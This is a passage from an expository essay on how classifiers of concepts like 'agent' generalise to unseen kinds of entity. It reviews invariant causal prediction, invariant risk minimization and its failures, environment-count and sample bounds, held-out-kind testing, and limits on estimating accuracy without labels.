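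In the running example, suppose the four labelled kinds come from a street where awake humans, rocks, trees and thermostats are equally common. The developer adds a clothes shop, where half the entities are shoppers and half are mannequins, and a hospital ward at night, where half are sleepers and half are thermostats. A mannequin has human form and a single body but none of the other features (10001), so she labels it a non-agent. She labels sleepers (11011) as agents. Each cell of the table gives the share of agents among the entities that the rule classifies as agents, followed by the share among the rest, or a dash if there are none.

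| Rule | Street | Shop | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "H" (human form) | 100%, 0% | 50%, – | 100%, 0% |
| "A and B" (acting now, living tissue) | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | –, 50% |
| "O" (goal organisation) | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| "O and S" (goal organisation, single body) | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| "H and B" (human form, living tissue) | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

"H" fails in the shop and "A and B" fails in the ward. The other three rules fit equally well in every setting but disagree on new kinds of entity. For example, "H and B" gives "no" for octopuses and uploads, unlike the other two.

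### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this kind of elimination into a statistical procedure with a guarantee. They assume that there is a set of features T* such that the label Y in every environment e follows

$$Y^e = g(X^e_{T^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

The function g and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the features in T*. The features themselves can have any distribution. In a causal model, the direct causes of the label meet this condition as long as no environment interferes with the label itself. The procedure has three steps:

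1. For every subset of the features, test whether the label depends on that subset in the same way in all environments. The test may wrongly reject a true hypothesis with probability at most α, such as 5%.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report only the features that belong to every remaining subset.

In one version of the test, Peters and colleagues fit a single linear regression to all the data and compare the mean and variance of its errors in each environment with those in the others. In their yeast example, the activity of one gene varied more in experiments where biologists had disabled other genes than in ordinary observations, so the empty set of features fails. When the regression includes the activity of a second gene, the difference is no longer significant, so the set containing only that gene passes.

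If T̂ is the set of reported features, then

$$P[\hat{T} \subseteq T^*] \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The result holds because T* passes its test with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, it is one of the subsets in step 3, so no feature outside T* can belong to all of them.

The guarantee still holds when the procedure reports no features. This usually happens with a single environment, because the empty set then passes. It also happens with the developer's three environments. The empty set fails there, because agents make up 25% of the entities on the street and 50% of those in the shop, but the subsets {O} and {H, B} both pass and have no feature in common.

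The developer could break the tie with brain-dead patients on ventilators (11001), if she is willing to label them non-agents. They differ from sleepers only in O. Suppose two wards have different proportions of sleepers and brain-dead patients. Any subset without O gives both groups the same description, and the share of agents among patients with that description differs between the wards. Every subset without O therefore fails, and the procedure now reports O.

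The guarantee is that the label depends on O. For uploads, the developer needs to know that the label does not depend on living tissue. The procedure cannot establish this, because {O, B} also passes.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that more than one subset of features normally passes the invariance test. The subsets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects, so adding a feature that isn't an effect of the label to the set of direct causes gives another set that passes. In simulations with eight features and three direct causes, the test accepted sets with such an extra feature between 92% and 100% of the time.

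Patel also shows that the direct causes are the smallest set that passes, but this favours {O} over {O, B} only if the environments meet two conditions. First, any subset that includes an effect of the label must have a different relation to the label in at least two environments. Second, so must any subset that omits a direct cause. If "agent" meant "O and B", these data would violate the second condition, because every entity with goal organisation in the street, the shop and the wards also has living tissue, so omitting B makes no visible difference. When the second condition failed in Patel's simulations, the overlap between the reported features and the true causes (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.41 to 0.03, and the procedure mostly reported no features.

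Even with suitable environments, the tests can wrongly reject the true causes. Patel tried two natural designs that should have done this 5% of the time, but in a linear simulation they did it 49% and 100% of the time. Environments that differ more are more informative, but they also make the test less reliable. When they differ strongly, they contain different ranges of feature values, which can look like a change in how the label depends on the features. The best design had error rates between 6% and 9%.

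Invariant causal prediction also needs a list of features, and the number of subsets to test doubles with each added feature. Five features have 32 subsets, while 30 have more than a billion. Photographs and written descriptions don't come with such a list, only pixels or words.

### Learning the invariant features

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, extended the idea to networks that have to find the features themselves. They give an example with three quantities. X₁ is random with variance v, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance v, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y. In one environment v is 10 and in the other it is 20, which gives these best linear predictions:

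| Inputs used | v = 10 | v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.952 X₂ | 0.976 X₂ |
| Both | 0.091 X₁ + 0.909 X₂ | 0.048 X₁ + 0.952 X₂ |

Ordinary training relies mostly on X₂, because using both inputs gives the smallest error in each environment. But X₂ is an effect of Y, so if someone sets X₂ to a million in a new environment, Y does not change and the prediction is off by almost a million. Only the rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone is the same in both environments. It is also the only rule that stays accurate after such a change.

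Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features with this property. Let Φ be a function that turns the raw input into features, let w be a classifier that uses those features, and let $R^e$ be the average loss in environment e. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

In words, training should find features that predict well and for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. This is hard to compute, since checking the constraint means solving a separate training problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version:

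$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w \cdot \Phi)}{\partial w} \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a single number, fixed at 1. The squared term measures how fast the loss in an environment would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when no small rescaling would improve the fit there. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy.

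They tested the practical version on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The network had to tell digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but the experimenters flipped 25% of the labels at random, so shape alone could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
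|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training produced a classifier that relied on colour. The IRM classifier was about 17 percentage points less accurate in training but about 50 points more accurate in the test. Nobody had specified that colour was the problem, and the only evidence of it was that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.

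The flipped labels were essential to this result. The developer's labels contain no errors, and "O", "O and S" and "H and B" all fit them perfectly in the street, the shop and the first ward. Each is the best possible rule in all of those environments, so each satisfies the IRM constraint. The labels on the mannequins and sleepers eliminated "H" and "A and B", as they would have in ordinary training. In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues similarly suggest that if some available rule makes no errors anywhere, aiming for zero training error is a sensible way to look for it, though it would take data from many environments.

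Errors in reading the features can make the test reject the right one. Suppose the developer overlooks goal organisation in 5% of agents. Among the entities she recorded as lacking it, agents then make up 1.6% on the street and 4.8% in the shop. The recorded feature therefore relates to the label differently in each place, and a precise enough test would reject it, even if agency depends only on goal organisation.

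### What has to stay the same

The argument from invariance first requires that the label arise in the same way in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments to change the features in any way and to vary the noise in the label within limits, but not to change the average label for given values of its direct causes. A concept classifier's labels come from the judgment of whoever assigns them. If the people labelling the shop use "agent" for anything that moves on purpose, and those labelling the ward use it for anything with interests, there may be no invariant feature, and any that a procedure finds may be invariant only by accident.

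The features that the developer wants to rule out also have to vary between environments. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't do this, because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting it by a variable can help, and Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the label has no influence on that variable. A developer of a classifier for "person" should therefore not split her data by whether the law grants an entity rights, since legislators grant an entity rights partly because they regard it as a person.

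Finally, the new cases must belong to the range of environments over which the relation holds. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its largest error over a set that includes hypothetical environments, even one in which somebody has switched off the Sun. The set includes only environments in which the label still depends on its causes in the same way. Whether a world with uploads belongs to the set depends on the earlier philosophical question of whether a change of material can affect what counts as an agent or a person.

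### How many environments are enough

Two environments were enough for the coloured digits, but Arjovsky and colleagues' proof for linear models requires more. If the input has d dimensions and the learned features keep r of them, the proof requires more than d − r + d/r environments, and these must differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways. For example, if the features keep five of ten dimensions, it requires more than seven environments. They could not prove a similar result for non-linear models.

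Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharp threshold in the number of training environments that invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs to exclude features whose relation to the label varies. In their model, each case has a label of +1 or −1 and two groups of features. For a given label, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the distribution of the environmental features varies. The classifier receives a mixture of both groups, with unlimited data from each environment. If the mixture is linear, the full IRM objective leads to a classifier that uses only the invariant features when there are more environments than environmental dimensions. With an equal number or fewer, the classifier also relies on environmental features.

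For example, suppose two environmental features have the same amount of noise. For cases labelled +1, their averages are 1 and 3 in the first environment and 3 and 1 in the second, and for cases labelled −1 the signs are reversed. Each feature is unstable, but their sum averages 4 in both environments, so it looks invariant. Adding the sum to the invariant features lowers the training loss without violating the constraint, so the classifier that minimises the objective uses it. In a new environment with averages of −1 and −3, the sum points to the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would have prevented this, because the sum averages only 2 there and no other weighted combination of the two features keeps the same average in all three.

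A classifier built on a language model may receive thousands of numbers for each description. If most of them are environmental in this sense, a developer relying on this theorem would need thousands of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that complex data will usually have far more environmental dimensions than there are environments available.

Their result for non-linear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that scores almost perfectly on the IRM objective and gives nearly the same answers as the ideal invariant predictor on the training environments. But in any environment whose averages are far enough from those in training, it gives the same answers as an ordinary classifier in almost every case. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The predictor relies on one set of features where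 the training environments have data and on another set elsewhere, so it resembles "agent\*", the concept that matched "agent" on the four labelled kinds and applied to nothing else.

This proves that such predictors exist but does not establish that training would find one. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the result also depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the features encode which environment each case came from. But unseen kinds of entity also barely overlap with the labelled ones, so the developer can't dismiss the result on that ground.

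### When the practical objective fails

Kamath and colleagues found trouble in a much simpler setting. They reduced the coloured digits to two features, one for shape and one for colour, each of which either agrees or disagrees with a label of +1 or −1. With the original percentages, the practical version of IRM finds the same predictor as the full objective. They then let shape agree with the label 90% of the time everywhere, and colour 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment colour agreed 10% of the time. The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label:

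| Method | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| IRM that only checks for rescaling | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 |

The version that only checks for rescaling did worse than ordinary training. When shape and colour point to the same label, the average label in that direction is 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second, but this version predicts 0.96 in both. When they conflict, the average label in the direction of the shape is 0.38 in the first and 0.50 in the second, but it predicts 0.29 in both. Its predictions are too high when the features agree and too low when they conflict. These errors cancel, so no rescaling would reduce the loss in either environment. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the label depends on the features differently in the two environments.

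All the trained predictors in this example follow the shape when forced to answer yes or no, so they differ only in confidence. That difference still matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide when to trust an answer. Kamath and colleagues show that the failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments, so it is not due to a shortage of data. With finite samples, even a truly invariant predictor will also look slightly variable, because the frequencies in two samples never match exactly.

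The choice of what must be invariant also matters. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, studied a training objective that makes the features of each class compact and keeps the classes apart. They added the requirement that the same way of coding the features be optimal in every environment. Features taken entirely from a picture's background can satisfy this requirement, and the resulting classifier is wrong almost every time once the backgrounds are swapped. This can happen because the requirement constrains how the features are arranged but lets their relation to the label change between environments.

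### Diversity, sample size and computation

Counting environments is a crude way to measure how informative they are, because ten shops full of mannequins are hardly better than one. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measure the diversity of environments with γ, which is roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, among cases with the same invariant features. They analyse a linear model with normally distributed noise. In this model, the label influences the spurious features, and environments differ only in the strength of that influence.

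If that influence is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. If it varies, and the variation covers every spurious direction, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

where k of the d dimensions are invariant and E is the number of environments. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the data requirement. Covering every spurious direction in this way takes at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions, which agrees with the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found. With fewer environments identification is still possible if the spurious features vary in a simple enough pattern.

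The developer's data contain both situations. Human form is diverse among non-agents because the shop has mannequins and the street doesn't. Living tissue has no diversity among agents because every agent has it in every environment. Collecting more examples of sleepers would not change that.

In experiments with artificial data, Zhou and colleagues correctly identified 20% of the invariant features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6. They also trained classifiers to label hair colour in photographs of faces, where it was associated with gender. When they removed a strong association from the training data, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 76% to 89% with ordinary training and from 82% to 90% with IRM. Better data thus improved ordinary training by 13 percentage points and reduced IRM's advantage from six points to one. A developer with a limited budget would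 probably gain more from looking for informative cases than from refining the training objective.

Even when diverse data determine the invariant rule, finding it may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a reasonable number of samples, but takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They prove that any efficient algorithm for these problems would also solve a certain sparse recovery task, which is to find a hidden combination of a few features among very many. If that task is as hard as they suppose, no efficient algorithm exists. Their hypothesis is motivated by, but not derived from, a well-known problem about finding hidden groups in random networks. The result concerns the worst case and holds even with only two environments. Identification is easier when the correlation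 between each spurious feature and the label visibly changes from one environment to another. With five yes/no features the developer can try all 32 subsets, so this obstacle arises only when a network has to find the features in raw text or images.

### Stronger assumptions, stronger identification

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, make stronger assumptions and prove that one base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to recover the whole causal graph (which variables influence which), even when the influences are non-linear. The same data also identify the functions that describe these influences.

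This result is compatible with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues because the two start from different information. Montagna and Locatello assume that the learner observes each causal variable directly, whereas a classifier in the earlier model receives an unknown mixture of them. They also assume that there are no causal loops or hidden common causes, that statistical independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph, and that the noise that produced the observed variables can be recovered from them. Every mechanism, not only the label's, must stay the same across environments, while the noise in every variable must change. The method requires continuous variables, so it does not cover yes/no features such as H and O.

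Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, assign each feature one of two roles. In the first role, the feature helps to determine the label, with a single coefficient that all environments share. In the second, the label helps to determine the feature, with a separate coefficient for each environment. The method selects the assignment of roles that is most probable given the data, and with enough data this is the right one. The proof assumes a linear model with normally distributed noise, and environments different enough that leaving out a true predictor or adding a spurious one would be detectable. Features unrelated to the label again produce a tie between several sets, so Zhang and colleagues add a step that selects the smallest set.

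A few labels from the new environment can replace some of these assumptions. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider a learner who has plenty of data from old sources, M candidate feature sets that might be invariant, and n labelled cases from the target. In linear regression, she can identify the best candidate if its average squared error on the target is lower than the others' by at least the order of (log M)/n. They also prove that no method can do this reliably if the margin is much smaller. The guarantee requires that the new cases' features not differ too much from those of the old cases, which is doubtful for uploads.

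Kostin and colleagues also explain why ordinary training often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. The available sources usually don't identify the invariant features, and when they do, those features may predict poorly. For example, a skin cancer model that uses only the causes of the disease may hold for patients of every skin tone, but it ignores symptoms that would help diagnose the patients at hand.

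### Assuming which changes leave the rule alone

None of these methods can remove "O and B" from the developer's list, because every agent she has labelled has living tissue. "O and B" also outputs "no" whenever "O" does, so it correctly classifies every non-agent that "O" does. More environments full of mannequins, robots without goals or brain-dead patients therefore can't separate the two rules.

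She can instead assume that changing an entity's material doesn't change its label. With seven kinds now labelled, 2²⁵ labellings of the 32 descriptions fit, and this assumption reduces them to 2,048. Half of those count uploads as agents and half don't, because an upload differs from an awake human in form as well as material. If she also assumes that changing an entity's form doesn't change its label, an upload has the same description as an awake human, so all 16 remaining labellings count uploads as agents. Only half of the 16 count companies as agents.

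The developer has reached an answer about uploads without saying what agency is. This is better than assuming the rule "O", because she can defend each assumption separately and data can sometimes refute one. For instance, if she had assumed that goal organisation makes no difference, the data on sleepers and brain-dead patients would have refuted that. But her two assumptions are claims about the concept of an agent, and the one about material goes beyond her data. A critic who accepts the assumption about form but rejects the one about material can still adopt "O and B" and classify uploads as non-agents.

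## Measuring error on kinds held out of training

The developer can measure how well her training method works on new kinds in general, even without a way to separate "O" (goal organisation) from "O and B" (goal organisation and living tissue). She removes every example of one kind from the training data, trains on the rest, and tests the classifier on that kind. An ordinary random split would leave some examples of every kind in the training data, so it would only test the classifier on new examples of kinds it was trained on.

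### Leaving out one kind at a time

Seven kinds now have labels. Awake humans and sleepers are agents, while rocks, trees, thermostats, mannequins and brain-dead patients are not. In leave-one-kind-out testing, the developer trains seven classifiers, each on a different six of these kinds, and tests each one on the kind left out of its training.

Suppose she leaves out brain-dead patients. "O" and "H and B" (human form and living tissue) both fit the other six kinds. If training returns "H and B", the classifier counts brain-dead patients as agents and fails the test. A final classifier that fits all seven kinds could not make this mistake, but the failure suggests that the same training method may go wrong on an eighth kind. A method that always returns the shortest fitting rule over the five features would return "O" each time and pass all seven tests.

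That method would also pass all seven if "agent" meant "O and B", but it would then be wrong about uploads. Leaving out sleepers tests whether the method generalises from active entities to inactive ones, but she can't test whether it generalises to uploads this way, because no entity she has labelled has goal organisation without living tissue.

She also has to remove closely related kinds from the training data together. Patients under anaesthesia have the same description as sleepers (11011), so if they stay in, testing on sleepers doesn't measure error on a new kind.

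### A bound on the share of kinds that fail

Suppose the developer trains one classifier, sets aside k kinds that played no part in its training, and finds that it passes on all of them. Passing on a kind means that the error rate on that kind is within the tolerated limit. Let p be the share of all kinds on which the classifier would fail. If the k kinds are independent random draws, the chance that it passes on every one is $(1-p)^k$. The largest p that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^k = 0.05$, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is

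$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Kinds tested without a failure | Upper bound on the share of kinds that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | 34.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For larger k, the bound is close to 3/k. A single failure among 20 kinds raises it from 13.9% to 21.6%. The bound does not strictly apply to leave-one-kind-out testing, which trains a different classifier for each held-out kind. It also stops applying if the developer sees a failure on octopuses, changes the features and tests on octopuses again.

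Extra examples of each kind help only up to a point. Suppose she tolerates an error rate of 1% and tests n random examples of each kind without finding an error. A kind with an error rate above 1% passes this check with probability at most $0.99^n$, so the bound becomes

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/k}}{1 - 0.99^n}$$

With 20 kinds, the bound is 21.9% for 100 examples of each, 14.6% for 300 and 13.9% for 1,000. More examples of each kind cannot bring it below 13.9%. With 59 kinds and 300 examples of each, it is 5.2%, even though that is fewer cases in total (17,700) than 20 kinds with 1,000 examples of each (20,000). If she mistook those 20,000 cases for independent draws of kinds, she would report a bound of 0.015%.

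*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) proves a general theorem of this form. The theorem requires a minimum number of data sources and a minimum number of examples from each.

### Where the kinds would have to come from

The bound requires that the tested kinds be independent draws from some source and that the kinds the classifier is later applied to come from the same source. A factory inspector can meet both conditions by picking parts at random from a crate, but the developer has no comparable collection of kinds to sample from. She tests the kinds that occur to her, and can score the classifier only on those whose labels she is confident of. People ask about uploads and companies because they are unsure of the labels, so the tested kinds probably differ systematically from the ones that matter.

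Octopuses come closest to satisfying the conditions. The developer could draw 59 animal species at random from a catalogue and ask experts to label them. Many species resemble one another, but the random draw still makes the choices independent. If the classifier got all 59 right, she could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 5% of the species in the catalogue. But most known animal species are insects, so that 5% could include every octopus. She could give molluscs a larger share of the draws, but the 5% bound would then apply to species weighted by their chance of being drawn.

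For companies, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate kind. A business register lists many companies, but they all belong to one kind. If she counted partnerships, cooperatives and limited companies separately, k would rise from one to three, although the classifier would receive the same description (01110) for all three. A wider source of groups would include families, crowds and parliaments, and she would have to decide how finely to divide them.

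Uploads do not exist, so no catalogue of actual entities can include one. A list of imaginary beings from philosophy and fiction could, but philosophers disagree about how to label many of them. Even if they agreed, a bound on the classifier's error rate on imaginary beings would be weak evidence of its accuracy on uploads.

*Rural Readiness* (2026) drops random sampling and lets an adversary choose the data sources. It proves nearly matching lower and upper bounds on the number of examples needed. An adversary is in some ways a better model of the developer's situation, since critics pick uploads because they expect the classifier to handle them badly.

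### Learning theory with sampled domains

Learning theorists call a source of data with its own distribution a domain. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, assume that nature first draws domains at random and then draws examples at random within each. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit this two-stage model to work by Baxter in 1997 and 2000. With N domains and n examples from each, the 2011 theorem limits the gap between the measured error and the expected error on a new domain to the order of

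$$\left(\frac{\log N}{n}\right)^{\alpha/2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on how smooth the learning method is. More examples shrink the first term towards zero but leave the second unchanged. To halve the second term, one needs four times as many domains.

In their own experiment, each domain was a blood sample of 10,000 to 100,000 cells from one healthy person, and the task was to pick out the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. They trained on ten people and tested on 25 others, where their method misclassified 2.29% of cells, against 2.32% for a classifier trained on all the cells pooled together. New patients at the same clinic are reasonably like random draws from the same population, but even if the classifier had been accurate for all 25 people, the bound would allow it to fail for up to 11.3% of new ones.

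These are averages over domains, so they don't show whether a rule fails completely on some of them. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25% may come from a rule that is perfect on three quarters of the domains and always wrong on the rest. They therefore study the share of domains on which the error exceeds a threshold, which is the quantity p above. They also compare a rule with 30% error on every domain to one with no errors on half the domains and 50% error on the other half. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is lower. Their method chooses the rule with the lowest error on its worst domain, which is the first.

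The earlier bound applies to a classifier that the developer fixed before the test. Dwork and colleagues allow the learner to choose a rule using the same k domains, which costs something. If some available rule does well on every domain, the share of domains on which the chosen rule fails is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

$$\frac{d \log^2 k + \log(1/\delta)}{k}$$

Here d is the size of the largest set of domains on which the available rules produce every possible pattern of success and failure. They prove that no method can do much better in general. Suppose "O" is correct and the learner chooses among the four rules from the original table. On uploads and companies, "O" is right about both, "O and S" (goal organisation and a single body) only about uploads, "A and B" (acting now and living tissue) only about companies, and "H" (human form) about neither. The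 four rules therefore produce all four patterns on two kinds, but they cannot produce all eight on three, so d is 2. If the learner may choose any labelling of the 32 descriptions and each description counts as a domain, d is 32, and testing a few dozen kinds guarantees almost nothing.

Sampling is still needed despite a recent attempt at a guarantee for small samples. The bound in Zheng (2026), *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, includes a term for the difference between the training and new domains, and Zheng concedes that "there is nothing we can do about this term". The term is largest when the training and new domains have no inputs in common, as with the labelled kinds and uploads. It is then about 2.4 times the greatest possible loss, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

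The other part of Zheng's bound, which is supposed to shrink quickly as data accumulate, rests on a faulty inequality. For example, suppose there are 100 domains with one case each, and the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The inequality implies that the chance of the average loss exceeding its expected value by 0.05 or more is at most $e^{-5000}$, but the true chance is about 18%.

### Benchmarks that hold out subtypes and sites

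Two families of benchmarks made this kind of test routine. BREEDS, which Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry introduced in 2020, uses ImageNet's category tree to define four tasks with broad classes. Each class contains several subtypes, and the test uses subtypes missing from the training data. For example, a classifier might learn "bear" from brown and black bears and then have to recognise polar bears. WILDS, which Koh and colleagues published in 2021, covers cases that occur in practice where the test data come from a different source than the training data, such as a new hospital.

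BREEDS is the closer model for concept classifiers, because its broad classes correspond to concepts and their subtypes to kinds. People agree on its labels (nobody disputes that a polar bear is a bear), so the benchmark tests whether a classifier applies a concept to unseen kinds as people do. It provides no evidence about cases where people disagree.

Such benchmarks usually have few sites. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists seven standard test sets, with four to eight domains each. Camelyon17, the tumour benchmark on which stain correction worked so well, has five hospitals. One hospital kept out of training supplies 146,722 images, which can establish the error rate there very precisely, but it is still only one hospital. If a classifier passed there, the bound would rule out only that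 it fails at more than 95% of hospitals, even if the hospital had been picked at random.

Salaudeen and colleagues also report that several earlier studies found no specialised method that consistently beats ordinary training on WILDS or on DomainBed, a similar collection. A developer therefore has little reason to trust a classifier just because she trained it with a method designed for new domains, and she still has to test it.

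### Estimating accuracy without labels

When labels are missing, a developer might try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled descriptions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove when this is possible. If she knows the full distribution of familiar inputs and labels, and the full distribution of new inputs without labels, she can determine the accuracy of every possible classifier on the new data if and only if her knowledge and assumptions fix a unique probability of each label for each new input.

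One direction is immediate, because anyone who knows the label probabilities can calculate the error. For the other, suppose that two sets of label probabilities, p and p′, are both compatible with everything she knows. Take a classifier f that answers "no" wherever p gives "yes" a higher probability than p′ does, and "yes" wherever p gives it a lower one. Then

$$\mathrm{err}_p(f) - \mathrm{err}_{p'}(f) = E_x\big[\,|p(\text{yes} \mid x) - p'(\text{yes} \mid x)|\,\big]$$

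where the average is over the new inputs. This is greater than zero whenever p and p′ differ on inputs that actually occur. The classifier thus has two different error rates that are equally compatible with the data, and no method can tell which is right. For uploads, let p follow "O and B" and p′ follow "O". A classifier that answers "yes" is always wrong under p and always right under p′.

The result concerns classifiers in general, and the accuracy of a particular classifier may be easier to determine. Suppose the developer knows that exactly one of two equally common kinds consists of agents, but not which one. A classifier that always answers "yes" is right half the time, whichever kind it is.

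An assumption can determine the labels, but the result depends on which assumption is made. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two common assumptions, and what follows is a simpler version of their example. Suppose a detector signals for 90% of agents and 10% of non-agents, and half of the familiar cases are agents. In the new data, it signals for 74% of cases. If only the proportion of agents has changed (label shift), 80% of the new cases are agents, and a classifier that always answers "yes" is wrong 20% of the time. If instead the chance that a case with a given reading is an agent has stayed the same (covariate shift), the same unlabelled data imply that 69.2% are agents, and the classifier is wrong 30.8% of the time.

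Blanchard, Lee and Scott identified a case in which labels from the new domain are unnecessary, namely when the distribution of unlabelled inputs determines the labelling rule. This is plausible for blood samples, where experts label cells after looking at how the measurements cluster. For uploads, it would mean that we could tell from enough unlabelled descriptions whether uploads are agents.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical way to estimate a classifier's error on new data. They choose a confidence threshold such that the share of familiar cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on familiar data. The share of new cases below the same threshold is their estimate. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, the estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On BREEDS, they were much worse for subtypes missing from training. The table gives the average error, in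 percentage points, of these estimates and of estimates based on how often two separately trained networks disagree.

| BREEDS task | Threshold, familiar subtypes | Threshold, new subtypes | Disagreement, familiar subtypes | Disagreement, new subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 29.6 |

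The familiar subtypes in this comparison also came from altered or newly collected pictures, so the extra error comes from the change of subtype. This extra error would be even larger for a classifier that had learned "H" and was always fully confident. The threshold method would estimate that such a classifier makes no errors on octopuses.

Another method shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the classifier's confidence scores on new data with the mix of labels in familiar data. It estimates the error as the smallest share of probability that must move between labels to turn the scores into that mix. On artificially corrupted pictures, the estimates were off by only about two to three percentage points. The method assumes covariate shift and an unchanged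 mix of labels. On the developer's street, a quarter of the entities are agents. If her classifier confidently answers "no" for every octopus, the method moves a quarter of those answers to "yes" and estimates an error of 25%, but the true error is either zero or 100%, depending on whether octopuses are agents.

### Which assumptions are enough

If accuracy is hard to estimate, learning an accurate rule for the new source is no easier. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions for a learner with labelled examples from the old source and unlabelled ones from the new:

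1. The inputs from the two sources have similar distributions.
2. Some rule in the hypothesis class has low error on both sources.
3. The probability of each label for a given input is the same in both (covariate shift).

They prove that if either the first or the second assumption is dropped, the other two do not guarantee successful learning. This holds for every learning algorithm that has no labels from the new source.

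Uploads violate the first assumption. The second holds if the hypothesis class contains the right rule, and the third holds if an entity's description determines whether it is an agent. A developer can therefore be correct that the concept stays the same and that her network can represent it, and still have no guarantee about the network's error on uploads.

A popular remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new ones. Ben David and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data, this greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other. In the running example, no labelled entity has the same description as an upload, so the developer would have to decide which entities resemble one, and that depends on the features she chose.

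Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that unlabelled examples can still replace many of the labelled ones in some settings. But even under very strong assumptions about how the sources are related, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Some researchers rely on an observed regularity instead of a theorem. In 2021, Miller and colleagues reported that across many models, higher accuracy on in-distribution data almost always went with higher accuracy on out-of-distribution data. If this held for concept classifiers, a developer could improve performance on unseen kinds just by improving it on familiar ones. But the regularity was observed on particular datasets, and it has exceptions.

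A classifier that scores better on familiar data can do worse elsewhere if it relies on a feature that is misleading there. For example, if the developer sometimes misreads O but never H, "H" scores better than "O" on her test set but is wrong about every octopus.

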